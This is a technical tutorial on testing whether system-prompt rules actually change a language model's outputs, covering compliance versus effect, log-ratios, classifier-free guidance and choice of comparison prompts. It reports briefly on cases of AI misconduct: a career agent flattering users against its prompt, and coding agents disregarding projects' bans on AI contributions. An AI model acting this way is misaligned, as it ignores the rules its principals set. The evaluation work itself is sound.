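# Measuring whether a runtime rule or prompt changes a language model's behaviour

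## What it means for a rule to change behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Companies that build products on such a model rarely retrain it for each product. Instead, they write instructions in plain language and put them at the start of every conversation. A runtime rule is an instruction of this kind, given to the model when it runs rather than trained into it. "Answer only in French" and "Do not give medical advice" are both runtime rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from two platforms where users publish their own assistants, and found an average of 5.1 instructions per prompt that were definite enough to mark as passed or failed.

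A rule changes a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently with the rule than it would without it. Reading replies written under the rule can show whether the model obeys, but not whether it would have behaved the same way anyway. Finding that out requires running the model again without the rule, or with something else in its place.

### How a prompt becomes a reply

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token $v$ in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score $z_v$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

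$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $x$ is everything in the input so far and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the input "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). It adds the token to the end of the input and runs the model again. A reply $y$ of $T$ tokens therefore has the probability

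$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

When a language model's replies are sampled, the same prompt can produce many different replies, some far more often than others. The model's behaviour on a prompt is the whole distribution of possible replies, and any one reply is a single draw from it.

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives them as one sequence. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains how a template joins the messages, using marker tokens to show where each turn begins and whose it is. Rules usually go in the system prompt, a message from the developer that the software places before the user's messages. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting does not update the model's weights, so a rule can act only as extra text in $x$. No code forces the model to give the system prompt priority over the rest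 of $x$. Mu and colleagues note that models learn this priority in training and often fail to apply it.

A rule cannot change behaviour if it never enters the model's input, $x$. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents (models that edit software using tools) on open-source projects with written policies on AI contributions. The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs.

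Suppose a software company's support assistant has a system prompt that includes the rule "Do not state prices; refer the customer to sales." A customer asks what the Pro plan costs, and the assistant has so far written "The price of the Pro plan is". The numbers in this example are invented, and we assume that only three tokens can come next to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Next token | Logit without the rule | Probability | Logit with the rule | Probability |
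|---|---|---|---|---|
| dollar sign | 4 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.21 |
| "available" | 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.58 |
| "not" | 2 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.21 |

The rule has lowered the logit of the dollar sign and raised that of "available" (as in "available from our sales team"). The logit of "not" hasn't changed, but its probability has nearly doubled because softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, and that sum has shrunk. The logarithm of the ratio between a token's two probabilities, its log-ratio, measures the rule's effect on that token at this point in the reply. The model still starts a price about one time in five with the rule in place, and avoids one about one time in six without it, so comparing one reply from each prompt provides very little evidence of the rule's effect.

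### Compliance is not effect

Suppose the company collects several hundred messages that ask about prices and runs the assistant on each one twice, once with the rule in the system prompt and once with the rule deleted. The shortened prompt is the comparison prompt. The company scores the two halves of the rule separately.

With the prohibition in place, 92% of replies state no price. That share is the compliance rate, and it looks good. But 88% of replies state no price under the comparison prompt either, perhaps because nobody ever gave the assistant a price list. The referral looks worse: only 60% of replies send the customer to sales. Without the rule, 5% do. The rule effect is the difference:

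$$\text{rule effect} = \text{compliance with the rule} - \text{compliance under the comparison prompt}$$

The prohibition changes behaviour by 4 percentage points and the referral by 55. The referral accounts for nearly all of the change, though someone who looked only at compliance would conclude that the prohibition works and the referral is the weak part.

The prohibition cut the share of replies that leak a price from 12% to 8%, which may still be enough to justify a sentence in the prompt if leaks do enough harm. No rule could have cut that share by more than 12 points. The four-point drop is also a net effect. The prohibition may have only prevented leaks in 4 of every 100 replies, or it may have prevented them in 10 and caused leaks in 6 others by mentioning prices.

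Low compliance misleads in the same way. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) audited a career-reflection agent built on GPT-4o against its own system prompt. The prompt told the agent not to flatter, but it praised participants in half of its turns. The instruction may have had no effect, but this figure alone does not show that, since an agent without the instruction might have praised people in nine turns out of ten. The coding-agent study compared behaviour with and without added prompts. Quoting a project's ban on AI contributions word for word left refusals at 0% for three of the four agents, so it had no measurable effect on their refusals. Reminders and quotations did raise the rate at which three of the four disclosed that an AI had done the work, to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

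Most published scores for instruction following are compliance rates. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes the usual procedure as putting an explicit constraint in the prompt and then checking the output. The best-known example is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which uses 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. One of its sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and adds "Use less than 487 words". The sample reply is about ten words long and passes, as almost any reply to that question would. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a newer set of 58 constraints that guards against overfitting to the older tests. Like IFEval, it scores only outputs produced with the instruction present.

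These benchmarks measure how often users will get what they asked for, which users do want to know. For some of IFEval's instructions, such as wrapping the whole reply in quotation marks, compliance and effect are nearly the same because few models do this unprompted. For the word limit, compliance and effect are almost unrelated, and a total score mixes the two kinds of instruction.

Some recent benchmarks account for baseline behaviour when they choose or label their rules. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) sampled replies to 100 tasks without any constraint and kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of those replies violated it. This removes the trivial cases, but a constraint that models meet 30% of the time by default can still pass. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) re-ran coding tasks on nine model builds with the target rule withheld,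 then used the results and hand-assigned labels to mark which rules oppose what models do unprompted. All 12 models in its main test scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on those rules than on the full set.

Both scores come from runs with the rules present, so that gap does not measure the rules' effect. If the labels are right, the effect of the opposing rules is probably large, because models comply with them 66% to 79% of the time and, by construction, would seldom do so by default. But the labels come partly from a majority vote among other builds, so the baseline for any one model is unknown.

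*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measures the difference directly by deleting single rules from coding agents' instruction files and comparing compliance on the same test cases before and after. Compliance fell by 27 to 33 points on each of eight models. When the deleted rule duplicated another in the file, compliance fell by only 12 points (27 cases). In those cases the comparison prompt still contained the other copy of the rule, so the smaller fall doesn't show that the duplicated rules are weak.

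### Three questions that need different tests

A rule can change a model's behaviour in at least three senses. It can change the outputs in any direction (influence), or it can move them towards obedience (the rule effect). The model can also respond to the rule's content, rather than just to the presence of an instruction in that place (dependence on content). The tests for these need different materials, and not all of them need a checker, which is a program, person or model that decides whether an output satisfies the rule.

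| Question | Prompts to compare | Outputs needed | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | With the rule; without it | Token probabilities for a direct measure; sampled text for an estimate | No |
| Rule effect | With the rule; without it | Sampled text is enough | Yes |
| Dependence on content | With the rule; with an irrelevant, reversed or otherwise altered instruction | Token probabilities or sampled text | Yes, if the test concerns obedience |

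Almost any added text shifts a model's logits a little, so nearly every rule influences the model in the strict sense. The size of the shift matters more, but sampled text measures it only coarsely. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The most probable answer is still "yes", so a count of changed answers misses the drop. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a default instruction, and the study compared the model's outputs under both versions on 20 held-out questions. For four participants in one arm, the new prompt changed none of the 20 outputs. Their edits may have had no effect, or may have shifted the probabilities without changing the text, and telling which would require access to the probabilities.

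A rule can also have large side effects when the compliance rate is high. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gave two small models bans on single features of writing, such as commas or the word "the". The models obeyed the bans in 93.7% and 95.6% of replies on average, but the quality of the compliant replies fell sharply. Under the price rule, an assistant could likewise never state a price but also stop explaining what the plans include, and a checker that looks only for prices would miss the second change. Conversely, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), several prompts changed the models' behaviour systematically without uniformly improving accuracy.

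The measured effect of a rule can be no more accurate than the checker that decides whether replies follow it. Canaverde and colleagues tested their checker, a language model acting as judge, on replies written to satisfy or violate a constraint. It correctly passed 88.3% of the satisfying replies and wrongly passed 0.7% of the violating ones. If those error rates held under both prompts, a true effect of 55 points would be measured as about 48. That loss is tolerable, but rules about tone or workflow are harder to judge. When Huang and colleagues replaced one judge model with another on 116 verdicts, the two models agreed on 62.1%.

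The question people most often skip is whether the change depends on what the rule says. If the assistant becomes more guarded about prices after the rule is added, it might have become just as guarded after any stern sentence that began with "Do not". Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in work that wasn't about rules. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so little of the change was due to gender.

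Part of the effect of a rule in a long list may also have little to do with the rule's content. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had models write a program from a numbered specification of security checks, then deleted one check from the specification. Attacks covered by that check succeeded in 0 of 84 trials before the deletion and 4 of 76 after it. The success rate across all nine attack cases, including some the check did not mention, rose from 2% to 6%. The counts are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

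A direct test keeps the request fixed and reverses the instruction. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave models of one family multiple-choice reading questions, first telling them to choose the correct option and then telling them to choose an incorrect one. On questions that a model had answered correctly the first time, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the correct option again in 95.72% of cases, compared with 4.15% for the largest, with 27 billion. The smallest model's first answers to these questions had all counted as following the instruction, even though nearly all of them stayed the same when the instruction was reversed.

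## How contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance isolate a prompt's effect

Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance change what a language model writes without retraining it. Both subtract one set of log-probabilities from another. When the two sets come from the same model, run once with a rule in its input and once without, the subtraction gives a log-ratio for each possible next token, which measures how much the rule raised or lowered that token's probability. Researchers built these methods to improve text, but the subtraction alone is enough to measure a rule's effect.

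### Subtracting a weak model from a strong one

Text that always follows the most probable continuation tends to be short and repetitive, while sampled text tends to wander off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, observed that small models have these faults more often than large ones. They ran a large model (the "expert") and a small one (the "amateur") on the same text $x$ and searched for the continuation $y$ with the largest difference

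$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(y \mid x)$$

In one pairing, the expert had 13 billion parameters and the amateur had 125 million. In the paper's opening example, the expert assigns much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would repeat earlier words, and only 0.1 to "1961", a correct continuation. The amateur also assigns high log-probabilities to the repetitive words, so subtracting its log-probabilities from the expert's gives "1961" a much higher score than either of them.

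Choosing tokens by the difference alone can produce absurd ones. In the same example, "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, so its difference is 10.6, far higher than that of "1961". Obvious choices can also score too low. After the word piece "unic", the piece that completes "unicorn" has a probability close to 0.99 under both models, so its difference is only 0.0006, and bad continuations score higher.

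Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by first discarding every token that is too improbable under the expert. The tokens that remain are

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{head}} = \{\, v : p_{\text{expert}}(v) \ge \beta \max_{w} p_{\text{expert}}(w) \,\}$$

The plausibility threshold keeps a token only if it is at least a tenth as probable as the expert's top token (β = 0.1). The original paper writes this fraction as α, which other papers use for something else. The threshold removes "NetMessage". In the "unicorn" case, the cut-off is about 0.099 and no rival token can have a probability above 0.01 or so, so only the correct completion remains. Comparing all possible continuations is intractable, so the method uses beam search, which scores one token at a time and keeps the five best partial texts at each step.

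Li and colleagues point out that the amateur can be the expert itself with part of its context removed, so the subtraction does not need two models of different sizes. The difference is then the pointwise mutual information between the removed context and the continuation, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the continuation is with that context than without it. If the removed context is a rule, this is the rule's log-ratio.

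### Deriving guidance from Bayes' rule

Classifier-free guidance uses the same subtraction but was developed for image generation. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, using a neural network's prediction of the noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) made these images match a label such as "malamute" more closely by using a classifier, a second network that estimates the probability of each label given the image. Training the classifier was inconvenient because it had to work on images that were still noisy. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) showed how to do without the classifier.

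The idea is easiest to follow with a rule $r$ in place of the label and a reply $y$ in place of the image. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of the reply without the rule and $p(y \mid r)$ its probability with the rule. A classifier would supply $p(r \mid y)$, the probability that the rule was in the prompt, judging from the reply. To favour replies that show clear signs of the rule, multiply each reply's probability by the classifier's output raised to a power γ, the guidance strength:

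$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y)\, p(r \mid y)^{\gamma}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total so that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule replaces the classifier with quantities that the generating model already provides:

$$p(r \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(y)}$$

The factor $p(r)$ is the same for every reply, so it disappears in the division. Substituting the rest gives

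$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{p(y \mid r)}{p(y)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Ho and Salimans trained one network to make predictions both with and without the label by randomly discarding the label from some of the training examples. Discarding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

Language models need no such training, because software can simply leave the prompt out. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used this fact to carry the method over to text. They applied the formula to each next token $v$ in turn, which in logarithms reads

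$$\log \hat{p}(v) = \log p_{\text{without}}(v) + \gamma\,\big[\log p_{\text{with}}(v) - \log p_{\text{without}}(v)\big]$$

followed by a softmax to make the probabilities add up to one. Both distributions are for the same position, after the same reply so far. The bracket is the log-ratio. Setting γ to 0 ignores the rule and setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding with the rule. Anything above 1 moves the distribution further in the direction in which the rule had already moved it. Every token now takes two runs of the model, which roughly doubles the computation.

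A third method, context-aware decoding, has the same formula in different notation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to believe a supplied document over what they had learned in training. Given a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, a LLaMA model still answered that the country had won two. Their method samples from

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

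where the $z$ are the logits with and without the document. Expanding the guidance formula gives γ log p_with − (γ − 1) log p_without, and matching the terms shows that γ = 1 + α. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, applied the α version to system prompts, with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" on the "without" side.

| Work | Symbol | Value that adds no guidance | Conversion | Main settings, converted to γ |
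|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | w | 0 | γ = 1 + w | 1 to 5 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | 1 | none | 1 to 6 |
| Shi and colleagues | α | 0 | γ = 1 + α | 1.5 and 2 |
| Dong and colleagues | α | 0 | γ = 1 + α | 1, 2 and 3 |

A reported strength of 1 therefore means no amplification at all in one paper and twice the log-ratio in another.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model systems have not widely adopted guidance when generating text, but the subtraction used in guidance is still useful for testing rules.

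### One step with three tokens

Suppose the rule is "Answer only in French", and a user who mixes French and English asks for the capital of France. Assume that only three tokens can start the reply. The numbers are again invented. "Paris" could begin a sentence in either language.

| First token | Without the rule | With the rule | Log-ratio | Guided, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "La" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
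| "Paris" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 |
| "The" | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.01 |

The log-ratio of "La" is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, or ln 3. The last column comes from multiplying each token's probability without the rule by the square of its ratio: 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 for "La", 0.3 × 1² = 0.3 for "Paris", and 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for "The". Dividing each product by their sum, 2.12, gives 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01.

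The rule does not change the probability of "Paris", and the log-ratio is correctly zero. Guidance still halves that probability, because it raises the probability of "La" and the three probabilities must add up to one. Anyone who read the guided probabilities as the rule's effect would wrongly conclude that the rule discourages "Paris".

Guidance also cannot create an effect where none exists. If the context leaves every probability unchanged, every log-ratio is zero and α has no effect, as Shi and colleagues note in a footnote.

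### Reading the difference instead of adding it back

Guidance multiplies the log-ratios by γ and adds them back into the model's output, but the log-ratios can also be examined directly to measure a prompt's effect without changing the output. Sanchez and colleagues did this for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" by ranking the whole vocabulary by log-ratio at each step of the continuation. Words such as "dragon", "Cathedral" and "skyline" ranked near the top, and words such as "Queensland", "1913" and "hostages" ranked near the bottom. They recommend that prompt writers use this ranking to compare a new prompt with the current one, by taking the log-ratios between the two.

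That is close to what a rule test needs, and it works on a single position in a reply without any checker. But their lists also contain many irrelevant tokens. Code fragments such as "guiName" and "soDeliveryDate" appear among the most discouraged tokens, though they were already unlikely to follow a sentence about a dragon. As with "NetMessage", the log-ratio does not reflect how often a token would occur, so an unfiltered ranking of a large vocabulary tends to have rare tokens at both ends.

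Li's plausibility threshold helps here as it did in decoding. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), by Mu and colleagues, combined it with guidance for system prompts, excluding tokens that were improbable under the prompt, however large their log-ratio. The combination worked well in practice, although Mu and colleagues note that it no longer follows from the Bayesian derivation. For a measurement, it is safer to apply the threshold to both distributions and keep a token that passes either test. A token that the rule suppresses is improbable with the rule, so filtering on that distribution alone would hide a prohibition's intended effect. Summary measures such as KL divergence need no cut-off because they weight each log-ratio by a probability.

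The difference between prompted and unprompted logits can also contain information that the most probable output does not show. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate pictures token by token, as language models generate text. Always choosing the most probable token given the prompt produced pictures of nearly one flat colour, whereas choosing the token with the largest difference produced highly detailed pictures, with more detail than under normal guidance. Both distributions ranked repetition of earlier tokens highest, so subtracting the logits cancelled this shared tendency. A rule could likewise have a sizeable effect on a language model without changing the top-ranked token.

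### Adding log-ratios over a whole text

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The log-ratio of a whole reply is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{with}}(y)}{P_{\text{without}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{with}}(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{p_{\text{without}}(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

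Both probabilities in the ratio must be for the same reply. The evaluator feeds one finished reply to the model twice, once after each prompt, and records the probability of each token in the reply. The model generates nothing during this scoring. Subtracting the log-probabilities of two different replies, one generated from each prompt, would mix the effect of the rule with random differences between the replies.

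In the French example, suppose that after "Paris" the next word is either "est" or "is". With the rule their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and without it 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that the rule has no further effect once a reply has settled into a language. A reply that starts "La" has its whole log-ratio of 1.10 from the first token. A reply that starts "Paris est" has 0 from the first token and ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 from the second. The rule therefore makes each of these replies three times as probable, but a measurement of only the first token would show no effect on the second reply.

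The terms of the sum also show where in a reply the rule acts. Rules about language or format will often affect a few early tokens and then have log-ratios close to zero, because the model is already likely to continue in the language or format of the text so far. A near-zero value late in a reply means that the rule makes little difference to the next token given what is already written, not that the model has stopped following the rule.

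### Raw logits carry an arbitrary constant

Shi's and Dong's formulas subtract raw logits, while the guidance formula subtracts log-probabilities. The choice doesn't matter for steering, because the logits and log-probabilities at a position differ only by a constant, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

In a measurement nothing removes the constant. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum, $\log Z$, and so

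$$z_{\text{with}}(v) - z_{\text{without}}(v) = \log\frac{p_{\text{with}}(v)}{p_{\text{without}}(v)} + \log Z_{\text{with}} - \log Z_{\text{without}}$$

The price example from the previous section shows the size of the error.

| Next token | Difference in raw logits | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| dollar sign | −2 | −1.38 |
| "available" | 2 | 2.62 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.62 |

Every raw difference is 0.62 too low. For "not", the raw difference is zero, although the token's probability has nearly doubled. Raw differences can still be compared between tokens at one position, since they share the same offset, but summing them over a reply also adds up the offsets, which vary by position. If the offset stayed at 0.62 for 200 tokens, the total would be too low by more than 120. Converting each run's logits to log-probabilities over the full vocabulary before subtracting removes the offset. The conversion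 should come before the sampling software discards improbable tokens, since a token with a probability of zero has no finite log-ratio.

### The unprompted model is not an average over prompts

The derivation used Bayes' rule to turn two text probabilities into a classifier. That is valid only if $p(y)$ is the average of the reply's probability over all the prompts that might have been in place, weighted by how common each prompt is:

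$$p(y) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c)$$

A language model without its rule does not generally satisfy this condition, because its output depends on how training shaped its responses when no rule is present. The classifier reading can then fail, as the French example shows. Suppose that half of all conversations contain the rule. The ratio for "La" is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so using it in Bayes' rule gives a probability of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 that the rule was present, which is impossible. The correct denominator is the average over both halves, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.75.

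Ho and Salimans trained their network partly on images with the labels removed, so its prediction without a label estimates the average over labels. They still warned that the difference between its predictions with and without a label need not correspond to any classifier. They note that with only a few labels, one could compute the average directly by running the model once for each. Someone choosing among five rules could do the same, provided that they average the probabilities of whole replies and know how much weight to give each rule.

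Most tests of a rule don't need a classifier. The log-ratio is an exact comparison of two distributions, whether or not either is an average over prompts. But because the distribution without the rule isn't such an average, the log-ratio can't be treated as the probability that the rule caused a reply, and the result depends on which prompt stands in for "without the rule".

### Guidance on tokens is not guidance on texts

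The Bayesian formula was about whole replies, but the software applies it to one token at a time and makes the probabilities add up to one at every step. Sanchez and colleagues move between the two versions with a ∝ sign, as if they were the same. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, do so too for image models that work token by token. Multiplying out the per-token version shows what the sign leaves out:

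$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \hat{p}(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{P_{\text{with}}(y)^{\gamma}\, /\, P_{\text{without}}(y)^{\gamma-1}}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} N_t}$$

$N_t$ is the total the software divides by at step $t$, such as the 2.12 in the three-token example. It depends on the reply so far, so different replies are divided by different amounts, and the result is not proportional to the numerator. With γ = 2, the French example gives the following shares of replies.

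| Reply begins | Without the rule | With the rule | Guided at each token | Guided as a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "La" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| "Paris est" | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| "Paris is" | 0.21 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

"La" and "Paris est" have the same log-ratio over the whole text, so guidance on whole texts keeps them in their original proportion of about 2.2 to 1. Guidance at each token changes it to 6 to 1, because the rule still affects the next token after "Paris". The second step divides by a normalising total, which is 2.71 after "Paris" and 1 after "La". For any γ above 1, this total is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the rule affects the next token. Per-token guidance therefore favours replies in which the rule's effect shows early over equally French replies in which it shows late.

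The same gap exists in low-temperature sampling. If the comparison distribution gives every token the same probability, guidance raises the model's probabilities to the power γ, and doing that at each token is the same as lowering the sampling temperature. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes out the per-token totals as above to prove that this generally differs from raising the probability of whole texts to the same power. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that the whole-text version favours tokens with a few very probable continuations, whereas low temperature favours tokens with many less probable ones. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), with a power of 2, answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain get a probability of 0.213 in the whole-text version and 0.308 at low temperature.

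Normalising once over whole texts is infeasible to calculate directly. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, for a related kind of text model, that the sum could have $N^L$ terms, where $N$ is the number of possible tokens and $L$ is the length of the text. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a reply of 100 tokens, that is 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) credits Bradley and Nakkiran with showing that guidance in diffusion models also does not sample from the reweighted distribution that the formula seems to describe.

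Sequential Monte Carlo offers an approximation. It extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each one to make up for the missing totals, and occasionally replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses this method for powers of a single model's distribution, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it for combinations of several models.

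The log-ratio remains an exact measurement for a text of any length, because summing it over tokens involves no renormalisation. The gap matters when someone uses guided replies as evidence about a rule, because the per-token procedure causes some of the changes in those replies.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) combined a model's next-token probabilities across several lines of reasoning, then used sequential Monte Carlo to check the per-token shortcut. The correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers and did not affect task performance. That experiment did not involve a rule, but the French example behaves similarly. The two kinds of guidance produce noticeably different openings, but about 99% of replies are in French under either.

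## Choosing what to compare the rule with

The log-ratio and the rule effect both need a comparison prompt, and there are several ways to write one without the rule. Deleting the only line of a system prompt removes the rule's length and tone along with its content, and leaves no instruction at all. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" in a refund policy changes only a number. The measured difference reflects every difference between the two prompts, so the same rule can appear to have a large effect against one comparison prompt and a small effect against another.

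The table shows seven comparison prompts for the support assistant's rule, "Do not state prices; refer the customer to sales."

| Comparison prompt | Example | What the measured difference includes |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | No system message | The rule's content, its length, and having any instruction at all |
| Default system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | The rule's content, minus whatever the default prompt does |
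| Irrelevant rule of equal length | "Do not predict weather; refer the customer to forecasters." | The rule's content, plus any side effects of the substitute |
| Rule deleted from a longer list | The other nine rules | What the rule adds to the rest, plus a shorter list |
| List shuffled | The same ten rules in another order | Order alone |
| Opposite rule | "Always state prices; never refer the customer to sales." | The effects of both rules together |
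| Counterfactual rule | "Do not state delivery dates; refer the customer to sales." | The part of the content that changed |

### No prompt and the default prompt

An empty comparison prompt suits someone deciding whether to give a model its first instruction. It measures the total effect of adding the rule, but it cannot separate the effect of the ban on prices from the effect of having any system prompt.

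A prompt meant to be empty may also contain text, because some chat templates insert a default system message when the developer supplies none. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, supplied no system message in their experiments and note that the Llama 3.1 template added its default system header anyway. If a template inserts its default only when the system message is missing, adding the rule also removes the default, and the comparison measures both changes. If the template inserts the default every time, both prompts contain it and the problem is much smaller. Printing the complete text that reaches the model under each condition shows whether only the rule differs. Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface may be unable to see that text, and should then report the baseline as "no system message supplied" rather than "no prompt".

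Writing out a default prompt in full, as Dong and colleagues did with "You are a helpful assistant", avoids the ambiguity. The comparison shows what the rule changes relative to an ordinary assistant, which is often what a developer wants to know. But the default prompt also affects behaviour. If the word "helpful" makes a model more likely to quote prices, the price rule will seem to have a larger effect when compared with the default than with an empty prompt.

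### An irrelevant rule of the same length

An irrelevant rule works like a placebo in a drug trial. It appears in the same place as the rule being tested and has a similar form and number of tokens, but its content should not matter to the request.

The irrelevant rule is most useful alongside an empty prompt, because the two comparisons divide the total effect exactly:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{rule}}}{p_{\text{empty}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{rule}}}{p_{\text{irrelevant}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{irrelevant}}}{p_{\text{empty}}}$$

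A difference in compliance rates can be divided in the same way. In the earlier example, 60% of replies referred the customer to sales with the rule and 5% did without it. If 9% do so under the irrelevant rule, 4 of the 55 percentage points come from having some instruction in the prompt, and 51 come from what the rule asks for.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a control of this kind. The study added a reminder meant to stop models from seeing links between unrelated things, and tracked its effect on the models' internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into more interpretable parts. The control reminder was roughly the same length, and for two of the tasks it only asked the model to consider both groups and answer in a clear format. Both reminders changed features related to structure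 and instructions, but only the real one substantially increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning. If the study had compared the real reminder only with an empty prompt, it would have attributed all of these changes to the reminder's message. The control was not perfectly neutral, because "consider both groups" is sensible advice for avoiding a biased comparison, so the study may have understated the real reminder's effect.

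A supposedly irrelevant text may still affect a model's behaviour, so its effect needs to be tested. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), which used a language model to simulate survey respondents, compared a placebo text with a control condition at three sampling temperatures. The average change in trust in an institution differed between the two by at most 0.06 scale points, well within the study's half-point margin for a negligible difference. But the study also included a text meant to be weakly positive, and a closer reading after the experiment showed that it worked as a negative one.

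Irrelevant labels had a large effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), where language models judged pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair came from the same model, so the labels carried no information about quality. With an ordinary judging prompt, three of the five judges still shifted by 0.42 to 0.49 towards the text that the label favoured, on a measure where zero means the label had no effect. A single irrelevant rule could have a similarly large side effect, and the result would not reveal it. Using five or ten different irrelevant rules and reporting the spread of results guards against this.

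Another weakness of the table's weather rule is that it contains the words "refer the customer to", which might prompt referrals by themselves. The more closely a control resembles the rule, the more of the rule's content it is likely to share. A useful compromise is a rule on the same subject that the request does not trigger, such as a ban on stating the prices of discontinued products. This controls for the mere mention of prices. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) included many such "distractor" rules in a test where models had to list which rules a conversation had broken. Distractors made up just over half of the rules at the easiest level, yet most of the models' errors, often more than 90%, involved rules that the conversation had either followed or broken. Capable models seem fairly good at ignoring untriggered rules, at least when judging a conversation rather than taking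 part in one.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, trained models on a few examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested more than 30 prompt templates and found that models often learned as fast with irrelevant or misleading templates as with good instructions. The evidence was more mixed for models that had already been trained to follow instructions and saw no examples. The finding is about how fast older models learned, so we can infer little from it about how a current assistant will respond to a system prompt. But it does show that good performance under a sensible instruction is weak evidence that the instruction's meaning helped.

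### Deleting one rule from a list, or shuffling the list

Most production prompts contain many rules, so the natural way to test one is to delete it and keep the rest. This measures what the rule adds to that prompt, which may be little if another rule duplicates it, as in *Agent Skill Evolution*. Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves every later rule up by one place. Replacing the rule with one of equal length that the test cases don't trigger avoids both changes.

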